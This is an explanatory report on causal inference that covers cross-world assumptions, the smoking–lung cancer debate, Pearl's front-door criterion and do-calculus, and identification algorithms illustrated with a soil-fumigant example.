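It helps to sort patients by how they would fare with and without the treatment:

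| Patients who would recover | No-effect model | Hidden-cause model | Split-response model |
|---|---|---|---|
| with or without treatment | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| only with treatment | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| only without treatment | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| in neither case | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

A large trial measures the recovery rate with treatment, which is the sum of the first two rows of this table, and the rate without treatment, which is the sum of the first and third. The difference is the share of patients whom the treatment saves minus the share whom it kills. The trial cannot separate these two shares, because no patient can be in both arms. Both shares are zero in the no-effect model and one half in the split-response model.

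An extra assumption can distinguish the two models. If the treatment never harms anyone, the third row is zero, and the difference between the two rates is the share of patients the treatment saves. Wang and colleagues point out that a causal graph cannot express this assumption, since it concerns how a single patient would respond under two treatments. The assumption might be reasonable for a simple nutritional supplement, but hardly for major surgery.

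Anyone who knew the full set of equations could answer these questions directly. In Bareinboim and colleagues' imaginary population, where doctors gave a drug mainly to patients with hypertension, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. About 90% of the untreated survivors would have died with it, so the doctors were choosing well. The records and a trial of the drug would not determine either figure, but we could calculate from them, by subtraction, that the drug could have saved at most 7% of the untreated who died and would have killed at least 85% of the untreated survivors.

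### Independent disturbances

Pearl usually reads a graph as a set of structural equations whose disturbances are independent wherever no arc joins the variables. In work with Linbo Wang, Richardson and Robins, who share Dawid's worry about this assumption, argue that it is much stronger than it looks. They point out that a disturbance can always be described as the list of values that a variable would take for each setting of its parents. If doctors choose a treatment A based on a patient's condition L, the disturbance of A amounts to two facts about the patient, namely whether they would receive the treatment without the condition and whether they would receive it with the condition. Assuming independent disturbances therefore means assuming that the lists for different variables are independent.

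Wang and colleagues count how much this assumes when condition L, treatment A and outcome Y are all yes-or-no variables. The lists have seven entries in total, one for L, two for A and four for Y (one for each combination of condition and treatment). Their joint distribution has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free numbers. Ignorability, which is all that adjustment requires, imposes 4 constraints and leaves 123. Independent disturbances impose another 104, leaving only 1 + 3 + 15 = 19.

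Most of these additional constraints are cross-world assumptions, which relate what would happen to a person in one situation to what would happen to them in another that rules out the first. One of them is that whether a patient would be treated if they had the condition is independent of how they would fare if they did not have it. Nobody can observe both, and randomising the treatment does not help. Wang and colleagues suspect that statisticians readily accept independent disturbances because regression models contain similar-looking error terms. Many of them regard ignorability as a very strong assumption, although in this example independent disturbances imply it.

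The assumption makes a difference when an investigator wants to separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through some intermediate variable M. For the direct effect, one asks how patients would fare if everyone took the treatment but M kept the value it would have had without the treatment. With independent disturbances and a graph in which treatment influences M and both influence the outcome, Pearl's mediation formula gives the answer:

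Σ_m P(Y = 1|A = 1, M = m) P(M = m|A = 0).

An invented example shows how this could go wrong. Without a certain drug, half of all patients exercise, and half recover whether they exercise or not. The drug makes exercise random, and again half of patients exercise. Half of the patients on the drug recover only if they exercise, and the other half recover only if they rest. How many would recover if everyone took the drug but exercised exactly as they would have without it? The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, which is right if patients' habits without the drug are unrelated to what they need on it. But if the people who would exercise without the drug are exactly those who need exercise on it, everyone would recover.

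No trial can distinguish these possibilities. A trial that assigned both the drug and exercise would find a 50% recovery rate in every group either way. We can observe patients' habits only without the drug and their needs only with it. Observing the same people first without the drug and then with it would work only if they had not changed in the meantime.

Richardson and Robins conclude that graphs should not carry such assumptions by default, because these break the link between causal claims and possible experiments. They prefer a weaker reading, in which a graph implies independencies only among variables that could all occur in a single situation. Robins proposed such a model in 1986, and the two later developed diagrams for it called single-world intervention graphs.

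Pearl responds partly with the argument he made against Dawid, that people judge mechanisms more easily than independencies. In the exercise example, a doctor who suspected a common cause of exercise and recovery could draw an arc between them, and the mediation formula would then no longer apply. Wang and colleagues agree that structural equations often make obscure assumptions easier to interpret. Pearl also rejects the idea that a concept must be testable to be useful. He argues that nobody can observe a probability distribution either, and that statistics would have been delayed if Bernoulli had kept to what is testable.

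That defence justifies using the structural language but does not answer the objection to this particular assumption. A doctor who leaves out the arc because no trial has ever shown a common cause of exercise and recovery would have made a mistake that no trial could reveal. Claims about direct effects of this kind therefore need separate support. Assuming independent disturbances would not help the court either, because the no-effect and split-response models both satisfy that assumption and still imply different conclusions about the patient who died.

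The dispute matters much less for average effects. Wang and colleagues point out that the proof of the back-door criterion uses only the truncated product, which also holds under the weaker reading. The adjusted success rates for kidney stones, for example, require no cross-world assumptions.

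## Smoking, tar deposits and lung cancer

In the 1950s scientists argued over whether a hidden common cause could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Doctors had found that lung cancer was far more common among cigarette smokers than among other people. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who had developed the theory of randomised experiments, replied that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In a graph with an arrow from smoking to cancer and a dashed arc between them for the gene, records of smoking and cancer alone cannot identify the effect of smoking on cancer.

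Fisher's critics answered in 1959 by working out how strong a gene would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Pearl suggested a different approach in 1995. If investigators also measured the tar in people's lungs, and if smoking caused cancer only through tar, they could calculate the effect of smoking whether or not the gene existed.

### Fisher's gene

Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, accepted that smoking and lung cancer were associated. But A and B can be associated because A causes B, because B causes A, or because something else causes both. Assigning A at random rules out the last two explanations, but nobody could forbid a thousand teenagers to smoke and compel a thousand others to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher thought that cancer might even cause smoking, since the slight inflammation of an early, painless stage could make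 people reach for a cigarette. He considered a common cause more likely, and genes were the obvious candidate. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, so smokers and non-smokers would probably have different cancer rates too if their genes differed.

A finding by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill helped Ronald Fisher's case that smoking might not cause lung cancer. They had questioned about 1,500 lung cancer patients and a similar number of other patients, and fewer of the cancer patients said that they inhaled. Heavy smokers, who were more common among the cancer patients, inhale more often than light smokers, so more of the cancer patients should have been inhalers even if inhaling did no harm. Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question.

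*Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher, 1958) reported the smoking habits of 51 pairs of identical and 31 pairs of non-identical male twins in Germany. The brothers had clearly different habits in 24% of the identical pairs and 52% of the non-identical pairs. This suggests that genes influence smoking, but not that the same genes influence lung cancer, or that they do so strongly enough to explain its association with smoking.

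### How common the gene would have to be

Smoking was very strongly associated with lung cancer. Abraham Lilienfeld's *The Case Against the Cigarette* gives death rates from the disease of 127.2 per 100,000 man-years for smokers and 12.8 for non-smokers, where a man-year is one man observed for one year. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Lilienfeld, Cornfield, Haenszel and three others asked what a gene would have to be like to produce such a difference if smoking did not cause lung cancer.

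Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers. Let r₁ be the risk of cancer for people with the gene and r₀ the risk for people without it. Since smoking has no effect, the ratio of the smokers' cancer rate to the non-smokers' is

R = (p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀) / (p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀).

Write D for the denominator, the cancer rate among non-smokers. A little algebra gives

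p₁/p₀ − R = r₀(p₁ − p₀) / (p₀D).

A harmful gene can explain a higher rate among smokers only if it is more common among them, so the right-hand side cannot be negative. Therefore p₁/p₀ ≥ R. If smokers have nine times the cancer rate of non-smokers, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need it. If 12% of non-smokers had it, the gene could not explain the ratio even if every smoker carried it. Zwahlen's commentary on the 1959 paper gives a ratio of about 60 for heavy smokers, so at most about one non-smoker in 60 could have the gene.

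The gene would also have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least *R*. Only just meeting both minimum conditions is still not enough. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) starts from a ratio of 10.73, from a study by Hammond and Horn. If a gene is *a* times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and multiplies the risk by *g*, it can produce a ratio of at most *ag*/(*a* + *g* − 1). With both at 10.73, this is about 5.6. To reach 10.73 with *a* and *g* equal, each would have to be about 21.

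The 1959 argument showed that anyone who blamed a gene of this kind had to believe in an extraordinarily powerful one, though it did not rule one out. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes a passage saying that "no such agent has been found or suggested". Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, says that the 1959 paper dealt Fisher's hypothesis a "deathblow". *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* instead credits trends over time. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, and a population's genes cannot change that fast. Fisher had objected that women's smoking had increased more than men's while lung cancer was rising faster among men. But men had taken up cigarettes earlier, and the disease takes decades to develop. In 1996, a study of identical twins of whom only one smoked found more lung cancer among the smokers.

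### The front-door criterion

Cornfield's argument works for smoking because the ratio of smokers' lung cancer risk to nonsmokers' is so large. If a treatment appeared to raise a risk by only 30%, a hidden cause that was 1.9 times as common among the treated and multiplied the risk by 1.9 could explain the whole increase. Pearl's method does not depend on the size of the effect.

Pearl's graph has an arrow from smoking (X) to tar (Z), an arrow from tar to cancer (Y), and a dashed arc between smoking and cancer for the gene. It has no direct arrow from smoking to cancer. Nothing confounds the effect of smoking on tar, so that effect is the difference in tar between smokers and non-smokers. The effect of tar on cancer is confounded only along the path tar ← smoking ↔ cancer, and adjusting for smoking blocks that path. Combining the two effects gives the effect of smoking on cancer, even though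 nobody has measured the gene.

Pearl calls the general condition the front-door criterion. A set of variables Z meets it, for the effect of X on Y, if

- Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y, meaning every path that follows the arrows forwards,
- no unblocked back-door path runs from X to Z, and
- X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

The causal effect is then

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(z|x) Σ_x′ P(y|x′, z) P(x′).

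Here x is the value the intervention gives X, and x′ ranges over all the values of X in the population, in this case smoking and not smoking.

Tar is a descendant of smoking, and statisticians usually warn against adjusting for anything the treatment affects, as the studies of birth weight showed. The front-door formula avoids this problem. It combines the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on lung cancer, which is estimated by comparing people with and without tar who have the same smoking habits. It never compares smokers with non-smokers who have the same amount of tar.

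### The three rules of do-calculus

Pearl derives the formula using the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). In each rule, X stands for variables already set by intervention and W for observed variables, and either may be empty. Each rule requires checking d-separation in the graph with some arrows deleted, counting dashed arcs as arrows into the variables at both ends.

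Rule 1 allows us to drop an observation that carries no information about the outcome:

P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. This is ordinary d-separation, applied after the intervention.

Rule 2 allows us to exchange an action for an observation:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths from Z to Y. If X and W block these, setting Z to a value and seeing it take that value have the same implications for Y.

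Rule 3 allows us to drop an action that does not affect the outcome:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. There is one exception. If a member of Z is an ancestor of W in the graph without the arrows into X, we keep the arrows into that member, because W can then carry information about its causes.

To derive the front-door formula, begin by averaging over tar, which needs only ordinary probability:

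P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P(z|do(x)).

1. Rule 2 changes P(z|do(x)) to P(z|x). Without the arrow out of smoking, the only path from smoking to tar is smoking ↔ cancer ← tar, and the collider at cancer blocks it.
2. Rule 2, applied in reverse, changes P(y|do(x), z) to P(y|do(x), do(z)). Without the arrows into smoking and out of tar, no path joins tar to cancer.
3. Rule 3 drops do(x), which leaves P(y|do(z)). Without the arrows into smoking and into tar, no path joins smoking to cancer.

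Now average over smoking:

P(y|do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y|do(z), x′) P(x′|do(z)).

4. Rule 3 changes P(x′|do(z)) to P(x′). Without the arrow into tar, the only path from tar to smoking is tar → cancer ↔ smoking, and the collider at cancer blocks it. In plain terms, putting tar into somebody's lungs does not change whether they smoke.
5. Rule 2 changes P(y|do(z), x′) to P(y|z, x′). Without the arrow out of tar, the only path from tar to cancer is tar ← smoking ↔ cancer, and observing smoking blocks it.

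Substituting these results into the two averages gives the front-door formula, which no longer contains the do-operator. This derivation did not use Rule 1, though some others need it. In 1995 Pearl did not yet know whether the three rules could derive every identifiable effect.

### An invented table

In *Causality*, Pearl illustrates the formula with numbers that he made up and that describe no real smokers. Half the people smoke, and 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs:

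| | Share of population | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |

Overall, 85.25% of smokers and 9.75% of non-smokers have cancer, so smoking looks catastrophic. For the front-door formula, first work out the effect of tar. If nobody had tar, the cancer rate would be the average of 10% and 90%, or 50%. If everybody had it, the rate would be the average of 5% and 85%, or 45%. Then use the effect of smoking on tar:

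- if everybody smoked: 0.95 × 45% + 0.05 × 50% = 45.25%
- if nobody smoked: 0.05 × 45% + 0.95 × 50% = 49.75%.

Smoking would therefore lower the cancer rate by 4.5 percentage points, because it makes tar 90 points more likely and tar makes cancer 5 points less likely, and the total effect is the product of the two. Using the adjustment formula on tar as if it were a confounder would instead suggest that smoking raises the rate by 80 points.

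The result depends on the graph as much as on the numbers. Among people with tar, the cancer rate is 17 times as high in smokers as in non-smokers, and in Pearl's graph only the gene can explain this. By Cornfield's inequality, a gene that people either have or lack would have to be at least 17 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. An investigator who found these numbers in real records would have more reason to doubt the graph than to conclude that smoking lowers the risk of cancer.

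The formula also needs some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it. These two groups make up only 5% of Pearl's population, but without them nobody could separate the effect of tar from the association between smoking and cancer.

### One more arrow

Pearl's graph joins every pair of its three variables (smoking, tar and cancer) with an arrow or an arc, so it implies no independence that investigators could test against records. It can fit any joint distribution of the three variables. Investigators must therefore use other knowledge to justify the arrows and arcs it leaves out.

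If smoke also damages the lungs in some way that does not involve tar, the graph needs an arrow from smoking to cancer. With that arrow and no gene, the same table implies that smoking raises the cancer rate from 9.75% to 85.25%, which are the raw rates for nonsmokers and smokers. If the gene may exist as well, the effect is not identifiable, as with any treatment that has both an arrow and an arc to its outcome. Smoking could then lower the rate by up to 12.25 percentage points or raise it by up to 87.75.

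A shared cause of tar and cancer creates a similar problem. In an invented example, half the smokers and half the non-smokers work with asbestos and wear masks that also keep out some tar. Among non-smokers, 10% of those in other jobs have tar, and none of the asbestos workers do. Among smokers, everyone in other jobs has tar, and so do 90% of the asbestos workers. A non-smoker with neither tar nor asbestos exposure never gets cancer, while a smoker with neither has a 71% risk because of the gene. Asbestos adds 19 percentage points to anyone's risk, and tar adds 5.

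These assumptions reproduce Pearl's table exactly. For example, none of the non-smokers with tar work with asbestos, so 5% of them get cancer. Many non-smokers without tar do work with asbestos, which raises their rate to 10%. Under these assumptions, smoking increases the cancer rate by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, but the front-door formula still gives a decrease of 4.5 points. The only change to the graph is an added arc between tar and cancer.

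### Doubts about the criterion

The statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth raised this problem in a comment published with Pearl's 1995 paper. The criterion requires a variable that carries the whole effect of the treatment and that the hidden common cause doesn't influence directly. Cox and Wermuth thought situations in which one could assume this with any confidence were "likely to be exceptional". In his reply, Pearl discussed the difference between causal influence and statistical dependence, but not how often suitable situations occur.

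In the tar example, Pearl wrote that the method worked provided smoking caused cancer only through tar. Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin called this misleading because it hid other assumptions. Smokers may be more likely to live in cities, for example, and so to breathe in tar from polluted air. Pearl apologised for his brief summary but denied that the graph hid anything. The assumption that nothing confounds smoking and tar appears there as a missing arc, and he argued that drawing a graph makes the investigator ask, for every pair of variables, whether an arrow or an arc is missing. That is a good defence of graphs as a way to list assumptions, but listing the assumptions does not make them true.

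In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the economist Imbens wrote that he knew of no application in economics that explicitly used the front-door criterion. He cites David Freedman, a statistician at Berkeley, who objected to the tar example because the gene might also affect tar deposits, smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens adds that something else, such as a person's workplace, might affect both tar and cancer.

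Measurement error can be serious even if the graph is right. Suppose a test for tar gives the wrong result for 5% of the people in Pearl's table, whether they have tar or not. The front-door formula then gives a decrease of 2.0 points instead of 4.5, because each group the test identifies mixes people with and without tar. *Causation, mediation and explanation* warns that misclassifying an intermediate variable can make the effect that runs through it look too small, and in Pearl's graph the whole effect of smoking runs through tar.

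In *The Book of Why*, written with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl says he has "no quarrel with Freedman's criticism in this particular example" and would defer to cancer specialists about the graph. The book still suggests that the front-door method could one day seriously compete with randomised trials, because it deals with confounders that nobody can observe or even name. Imbens finds this unsatisfactory, since Freedman was not a cancer specialist either but was willing to argue about the assumptions. If those who use the example will not defend it, Imbens finds it hard to imagine that many credible applications remain to be found.

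Pearl's answer is adequate for the mathematics, since a made-up example can illustrate a theorem, but it leaves the practical question open. Imbens thinks the same difficulty affects graphs in general. He agrees that graphs are clearer than traditional econometric notation, and that few economists could work out by hand whether an effect is identifiable in a complicated graph. But he thinks it is harder to persuade a sceptical audience that an arrow is absent, since anyone can suggest a reason to add one, especially in the social sciences, where most things influence each other at least a little. Economists therefore prefer a few familiar designs with a small number of variables. He adds that they rely on assumptions that graphs do not easily express, for instance that a higher price never increases demand.

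Elias Bareinboim, whose work with Pearl's three levels appears earlier in this report, argued on Twitter that potential outcomes are already hard to use with three or four variables and would hardly work with a hundred. The economist Jason Abaluck replied that nobody should draw conclusions from a graph of a hundred variables. Both have a point, but they are discussing different problems. Graphs help investigators who already have good reasons for leaving arrows out, and Abaluck advises looking for situations that provide such reasons.

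### Looking for real applications

Paul Rosenbaum, another commentator on Pearl's 1995 paper, made an early application of the criterion to the Coronary Drug Project, intending to discredit it. He drew a chain from assigned treatment to the amount of clofibrate consumed to survival. With this chain, the front-door formula counts the lower death rate among men who took clofibrate faithfully as an effect of the drug, although the trial as a whole found hardly any benefit.

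Pearl replied that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong graph. Pill-taking and survival are confounded, so the graph needs an arc between them, and the criterion fails. Pearl is right about the theorem, but Rosenbaum's example is still a useful warning, because the chain looks plausible yet gives the wrong answer, and seeing why requires knowledge about the patients. Rosenbaum preferred conclusions that hold despite large errors in their assumptions, and he gave Cornfield's argument about heavy smoking as an example.

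Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin (2018) used a similar chain to study a job-training programme, the National Job Training Partnership Act Study. The treatment was signing up, the intermediate variable was actually enrolling, and the outcome was later earnings. Nobody could enrol without signing up, which simplifies the formula. For people who signed up, the estimated effect is the share who enrolled multiplied by the difference in earnings between those who enrolled and those who did not. If 60% enrolled and later earned $1,000 more than the others, the estimated effect of signing up would be $600 on average.

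This estimate needs no comparison with people who never signed up, which helps when investigators cannot find a similar group. But it assumes that people who sign up and then drop out are otherwise like those who enrol, and motivation or a better job offer could easily make them different. Imbens points out that Glynn and Kashin themselves say the assumptions "will not hold for job training programs". Glynn and Kashin's main argument is that the front-door estimate can be less biased than ordinary adjustment even when its assumptions are false, which they show by deriving formulas for the bias of each.

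Imbens compares the front-door criterion with instrumental variables to explain what a more convincing application would need. An instrumental variable affects the treatment, and it affects the outcome only through the treatment. For example, a draft lottery number influences whether a man serves in the army. The front-door criterion similarly assumes that smoking affects cancer only through tar. It also assumes that tar and cancer have no unmeasured common cause. A lottery can guarantee that an instrument and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause, but Imbens argues that no feature of the design can guarantee this for an intermediate variable such as tar.

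Marc Bellemare, Jeffrey Bloem and Noah Wexler, in *The Paper of How*, found a case that comes close. They asked whether sharing an Uber or Lyft ride with a stranger makes passengers tip less. The treatment is agreeing to share, and the intermediate variable is whether the ride is actually shared. Passengers who agree to share may be thriftier than others, so a simple comparison of tips is confounded. But once a passenger has agreed, the company's algorithm decides whether to add another rider, without information about how generous the passenger is.

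The algorithm depends on where and when people travel, which may also be related to tipping. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler therefore compared rides with the same origin and destination in the same two-hour period. They also accounted for the fare, because agreeing to share may make a ride cheaper, and the price could affect the tip even if nobody else got in. They found that most of the difference in tipping came from the kind of passenger who agrees to share, and little from sharing itself.

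This is much better evidence for the missing arc than anyone has offered for tar, because the investigators know roughly how the intermediate variable gets its value. The assumption that agreeing to share affects tips only through actual sharing is still open to doubt. A passenger who agreed to share but rode alone might feel lucky and tip more, and investigators could not use the records to distinguish that from the effect of sharing.

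## Soil fumigants and the general test for identifiability

Pearl opened his 1995 paper with a problem that he credits to the statistician William Cochran. Neither the back-door nor the front-door criterion can solve it. Farmers fumigate soil to protect oats from eelworms, tiny worms that attack the roots. Investigators want to know how much fumigating changes the yield, but they can't randomise because the farmers insist on choosing which plots to treat. The farmers base that choice on last year's eelworm population, which the investigators don't know and which is strongly correlated with this year's. But the investigators can count the eelworms in soil samples before the treatment, after it and at the end of the season.

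### The graph and its missing arrows

Let X be fumigation, Y the yield, and Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ the three counts in order of time. Last year's population influences X, Z₁ and the number of birds and other predators. The predators influence Z₃. Nobody has measured last year's population or the predators. The remaining arrows run from X and Z₁ to Z₂, from Z₂ to Z₃, and from X, Z₂ and Z₃ to Y. Replacing the two unmeasured populations with dashed arcs gives an arc between each pair of X, Z₁ and Z₃.

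The missing arrow from Z₁ to Y represents the assumption that eelworms present before the treatment harm the oats only through the later populations. The arrow from X to Z₃ is missing because the chemicals are active only for a short time, so they should not affect how fast the surviving eelworms multiply. No arc touches Z₂ or Y, which rules out, for example, a difference in soil that affects both the yield and the farmer's choice. Pearl asked whether these assumptions are enough to compute the effect, without defending the assumptions themselves.

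The back-door criterion fails here because adjusting for Z₁ leaves the path X ↔ Z₃ → Y open, and the criterion does not allow adjusting for Z₃, which is a descendant of X. The front-door criterion fails because fumigation may affect the oats other than through the measured variables.

### Splitting the graph into groups

Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, found a simpler method than searching for a sequence of do-calculus steps. They put two variables in the same group if a path made entirely of dashed arcs joins them. The fumigant graph has three groups: {X, Z₁, Z₃}, {Z₂} and {Y}.

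The joint distribution is a product of one factor for each group. A group's factor is the distribution its variables would have if somebody set all the other variables from outside. It can always be computed from observational data. List the variables so that causes come before effects, here Z₁, X, Z₂, Z₃, Y, take the probability of each variable in the group given everything earlier in the list, and multiply. This gives

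- for {X, Z₁, Z₃}: P(z₁, x) P(z₃|z₁, z₂, x)
- for {Z₂}: P(z₂|z₁, x)
- for {Y}: P(y|x, z₂, z₃), without z₁, because the graph makes Y independent of Z₁ given the other three.

Fumigating every plot replaces the equation for X, which belongs to the first of these factors. Neither Z₁ nor Z₃ has X as a parent, so removing the equation changes that factor in the same way as summing it over both values of X. The other two factors stay as they are, with X equal to the value imposed. Multiplying the three and summing over the counts gives the formula that Pearl published:

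P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x, z₂, z₃) P(z₂|z₁, x) Σ_x′ P(z₃|z₁, z₂, x′) P(z₁, x′),

where the outer sum runs over z₁, z₂ and z₃.

Some invented numbers show what the formula does. Suppose each count is either high or low, and the records of many plots look like this:

| First count | Fumigated | Share of plots | Third count high, if second was low | Third count high, if second was high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
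| High | Yes | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| High | No | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Low | Yes | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Low | No | 40% | 20% | 50% |

The second count is high on 30% of fumigated plots that started with a high count and on 10% of those that started with a low one. Without fumigation, the figures are 90% and 30%. The yield averages 6 tonnes per hectare on unfumigated plots where the second and third counts are both low. A high second count reduces it by 1 tonne, a high third count by 2 tonnes, and fumigation by 0.2 tonnes, because the chemical slightly harms the oats.

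In these records fumigated plots yield 4.26 tonnes and unfumigated plots 4.85, so fumigation looks harmful. Adjusting for the first count makes it look almost useless, with yields of 4.48 tonnes with it and 4.44 without. But fumigated plots also have higher third counts than unfumigated plots with the same earlier counts. In this graph the chemical can't cause that difference, so it must come from last year's eelworms and the predators.

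The formula removes this difference by averaging over what the farmers chose. For example, among plots with a high first count and a low second count, it uses a rate of (0.4 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%)/0.5 = 56% for the third count, whether or not the plot is to be fumigated. The resulting average yield is 4.68 tonnes if every plot is fumigated and 4.24 if none is, so fumigation adds 0.44 tonnes.

### Changing one assumption at a time

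Tian and Pearl also gave a quick test for a single treatment. The effect of X on all the other variables together is identifiable exactly when no path of dashed arcs connects X to one of its children. For the effect on one outcome, it is enough that no such path exists in the graph restricted to the outcome and its ancestors. The test covers every case that the back-door and front-door criteria cover. In the fumigant graph, the children of X are Z₂ and Y, and paths of dashed arcs from X reach only Z₁ and Z₃, so the effect is identifiable.

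Some of the missing arrows don't matter. If farmers looked at the first count before deciding, the graph would need an arrow from Z₁ to X, but the formula would stay the same because X and Z₁ already share a group. An arrow from Z₁ to Z₃ would not change the formula either, for the same reason. But if the fumigant lingered and slowed the growth of the survivors, Z₃ would become a child of X with an arc joining the two, and the effect would not be identifiable.

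A hidden common cause of the third count and the yield also makes the effect of fumigation on yield unidentifiable, as Pearl noted, because the path X ↔ Z₃ ↔ Y then connects X to its child Y. Suppose U₁, the hidden cause of X and Z₃, equals 1 on 20% of plots, and U₂, the hidden cause of Z₃ and Y, independently equals 1 on 90%. Farmers fumigate the plots with U₁ = 1, and the third count is high when U₁ and U₂ differ. In one model the yield is good wherever U₂ = 1. In another it is good on fumigated plots with a low third count and on unfumigated plots with a high one. The second model makes no agronomic sense, but the graph allows any function, and the records are identical because both rules give good yields on exactly the plots with U₂ = 1. (A small chance of error in the yield, the same in both models, would make every combination of values possible.) Fumigating every plot would leave 90%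 of yields good in the first model and only 26% in the second.

If a hidden cause instead affects the second count and the yield, the effect remains identifiable, because the groups are now {X, Z₁, Z₃} and {Z₂, Y}, and no path of arcs leads from X to Z₂ or Y. Pearl wrote that this would not invalidate his formula, but the formula has to change. Z₂ is a collider on the path Z₁ → Z₂ ↔ Y, so once we know the second count, the first count carries information about the yield. Tian and Pearl's rule conditions each variable on everything earlier in the list, and here nothing can be dropped, so the yield term must be P(y|x, z₁, z₂, z₃).

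The omission can make fumigation appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose half the plots are damp, regardless of fumigation or the first count. Oats do well on damp plots and badly on dry ones, and fumigation has no effect. The second count is high only on damp plots where the first count was high, and the third count is high or low at random with equal probability. As in the table, the first count is high on 80% of fumigated plots and 20% of the others. Pearl's published formula then predicts good yields on 37.5% of plots if everyone fumigates and 58.3% if nobody does. Including z₁ in the yield term gives the correct answer of 50% in both cases.

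### An algorithm for every graph

An effect on a single outcome may fail Tian and Pearl's test and still be identifiable. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl settled which effects are identifiable, for all graphs and any number of treatments and outcomes, in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (2006). Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta did so independently the same year. Both pairs built on Tian's method of groups. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser 2023) gives a modern version of the algorithm, which runs roughly as follows.

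1. Take the treatments out of the graph and keep only the outcome and the variables that still influence it.
2. Split what is left into groups joined by dashed arcs. The effect is the product of the groups' factors, summed over everything except the outcome.
3. To find each factor, return to the full graph and try to fix every variable outside the group, one at a time. A variable is ready for fixing if no path of dashed arcs joins it to any of its own descendants. Fixing it means dividing the distribution by the variable's probability given everything that is not its descendant, and then deleting the arrows and arcs that point into it.

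Deleting arrows and arcs can only make other variables ready. The algorithm therefore never has to backtrack, and it runs quickly.

For the fumigants, step 1 keeps the three counts and the yield, and step 2 gives the groups {Z₁, Z₃}, {Z₂} and {Y}. Finding the factor for {Z₁, Z₃} requires fixing Y, Z₂ and X. Y can be fixed immediately because it has no descendants. X can't be fixed yet, because Z₃ is its descendant through Z₂ and an arc joins X and Z₃. Z₂ can be fixed, and dividing by P(z₂|z₁, x) leaves P(z₁, x) P(z₃|z₁, z₂, x). Fixing Z₂ also deletes the arrow from X to Z₂, so X has no descendants left and can be fixed by summing over its values. This sum is the last part of Pearl's formula.

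If the fumigant lingered, the arrow from X to Z₃ would survive every deletion and X would never become ready. When the algorithm gets stuck like this, the graph contains a pattern that Shpitser and Pearl called a hedge. A hedge consists of two sets of variables, one inside the other, such that

- dashed arcs join the members of each set into a single group,
- the larger set contains a treatment and the smaller one does not,
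- the two sets have the same roots, and every other member leads to a root by arrows that stay inside its set, and
- each root is the outcome or influences it along a path that avoids the treatments.

The smallest hedge occurs when X and Y are joined by both an arrow and an arc, and its sets are {Y} and {X, Y}. For the lingering fumigant, the sets are {Z₃} and {X, Z₃}. For the hidden cause of third count and yield, they are {Y} and {X, Z₃, Y}. Whenever a graph contains a hedge for an effect, there are two models of that graph with the same distribution of records but different values for the effect.

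The 2006 paper slightly misstated this result, and Shpitser corrected it. The original version declared an effect unidentifiable if there was a hedge for any subset of the treatments. But setting two variables together can be easier than setting one. With the lingering fumigant, nobody could compute the effect of fumigating alone. If somebody also imposed the eelworm population at the end of the season, the hidden link between X and Z₃ would no longer matter, and the effect of both actions together would be

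Σ P(y|x, z₂, z₃) P(z₂|z₁, x) P(z₁),

summed over z₁ and z₂. The correct condition is that the algorithm fails if and only if there is a hedge for the exact effect in question.

### What completeness means

An algorithm of this kind is complete if it finds a formula for every identifiable effect. If a complete algorithm fails to find one, no other analysis of the same data under the same graph can identify the effect. Completeness of the do-calculus is a separate property, meaning that every identifiable effect can be derived using the three rules and ordinary probability. In 1995, Pearl left open whether the do-calculus was complete.

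*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012, first presented in 2006) proved that the rules of the calculus can derive every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta's algorithm uses only two operations, summing out variables that don't influence the rest of a set and splitting a set into groups, and they showed that the rules can reproduce both. They also found that Rule 1 is redundant. Where it permits dropping an observation, Rule 2 permits exchanging the observation for an action, and Rule 3 then permits dropping the action. They admitted that people who work with causal graphs might find the resulting derivations hard to follow.

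The algorithm is complete only with respect to what follows from the graph alone. Someone who also knows that all the influences are linear can sometimes identify an effect that the algorithm classifies as unidentifiable.

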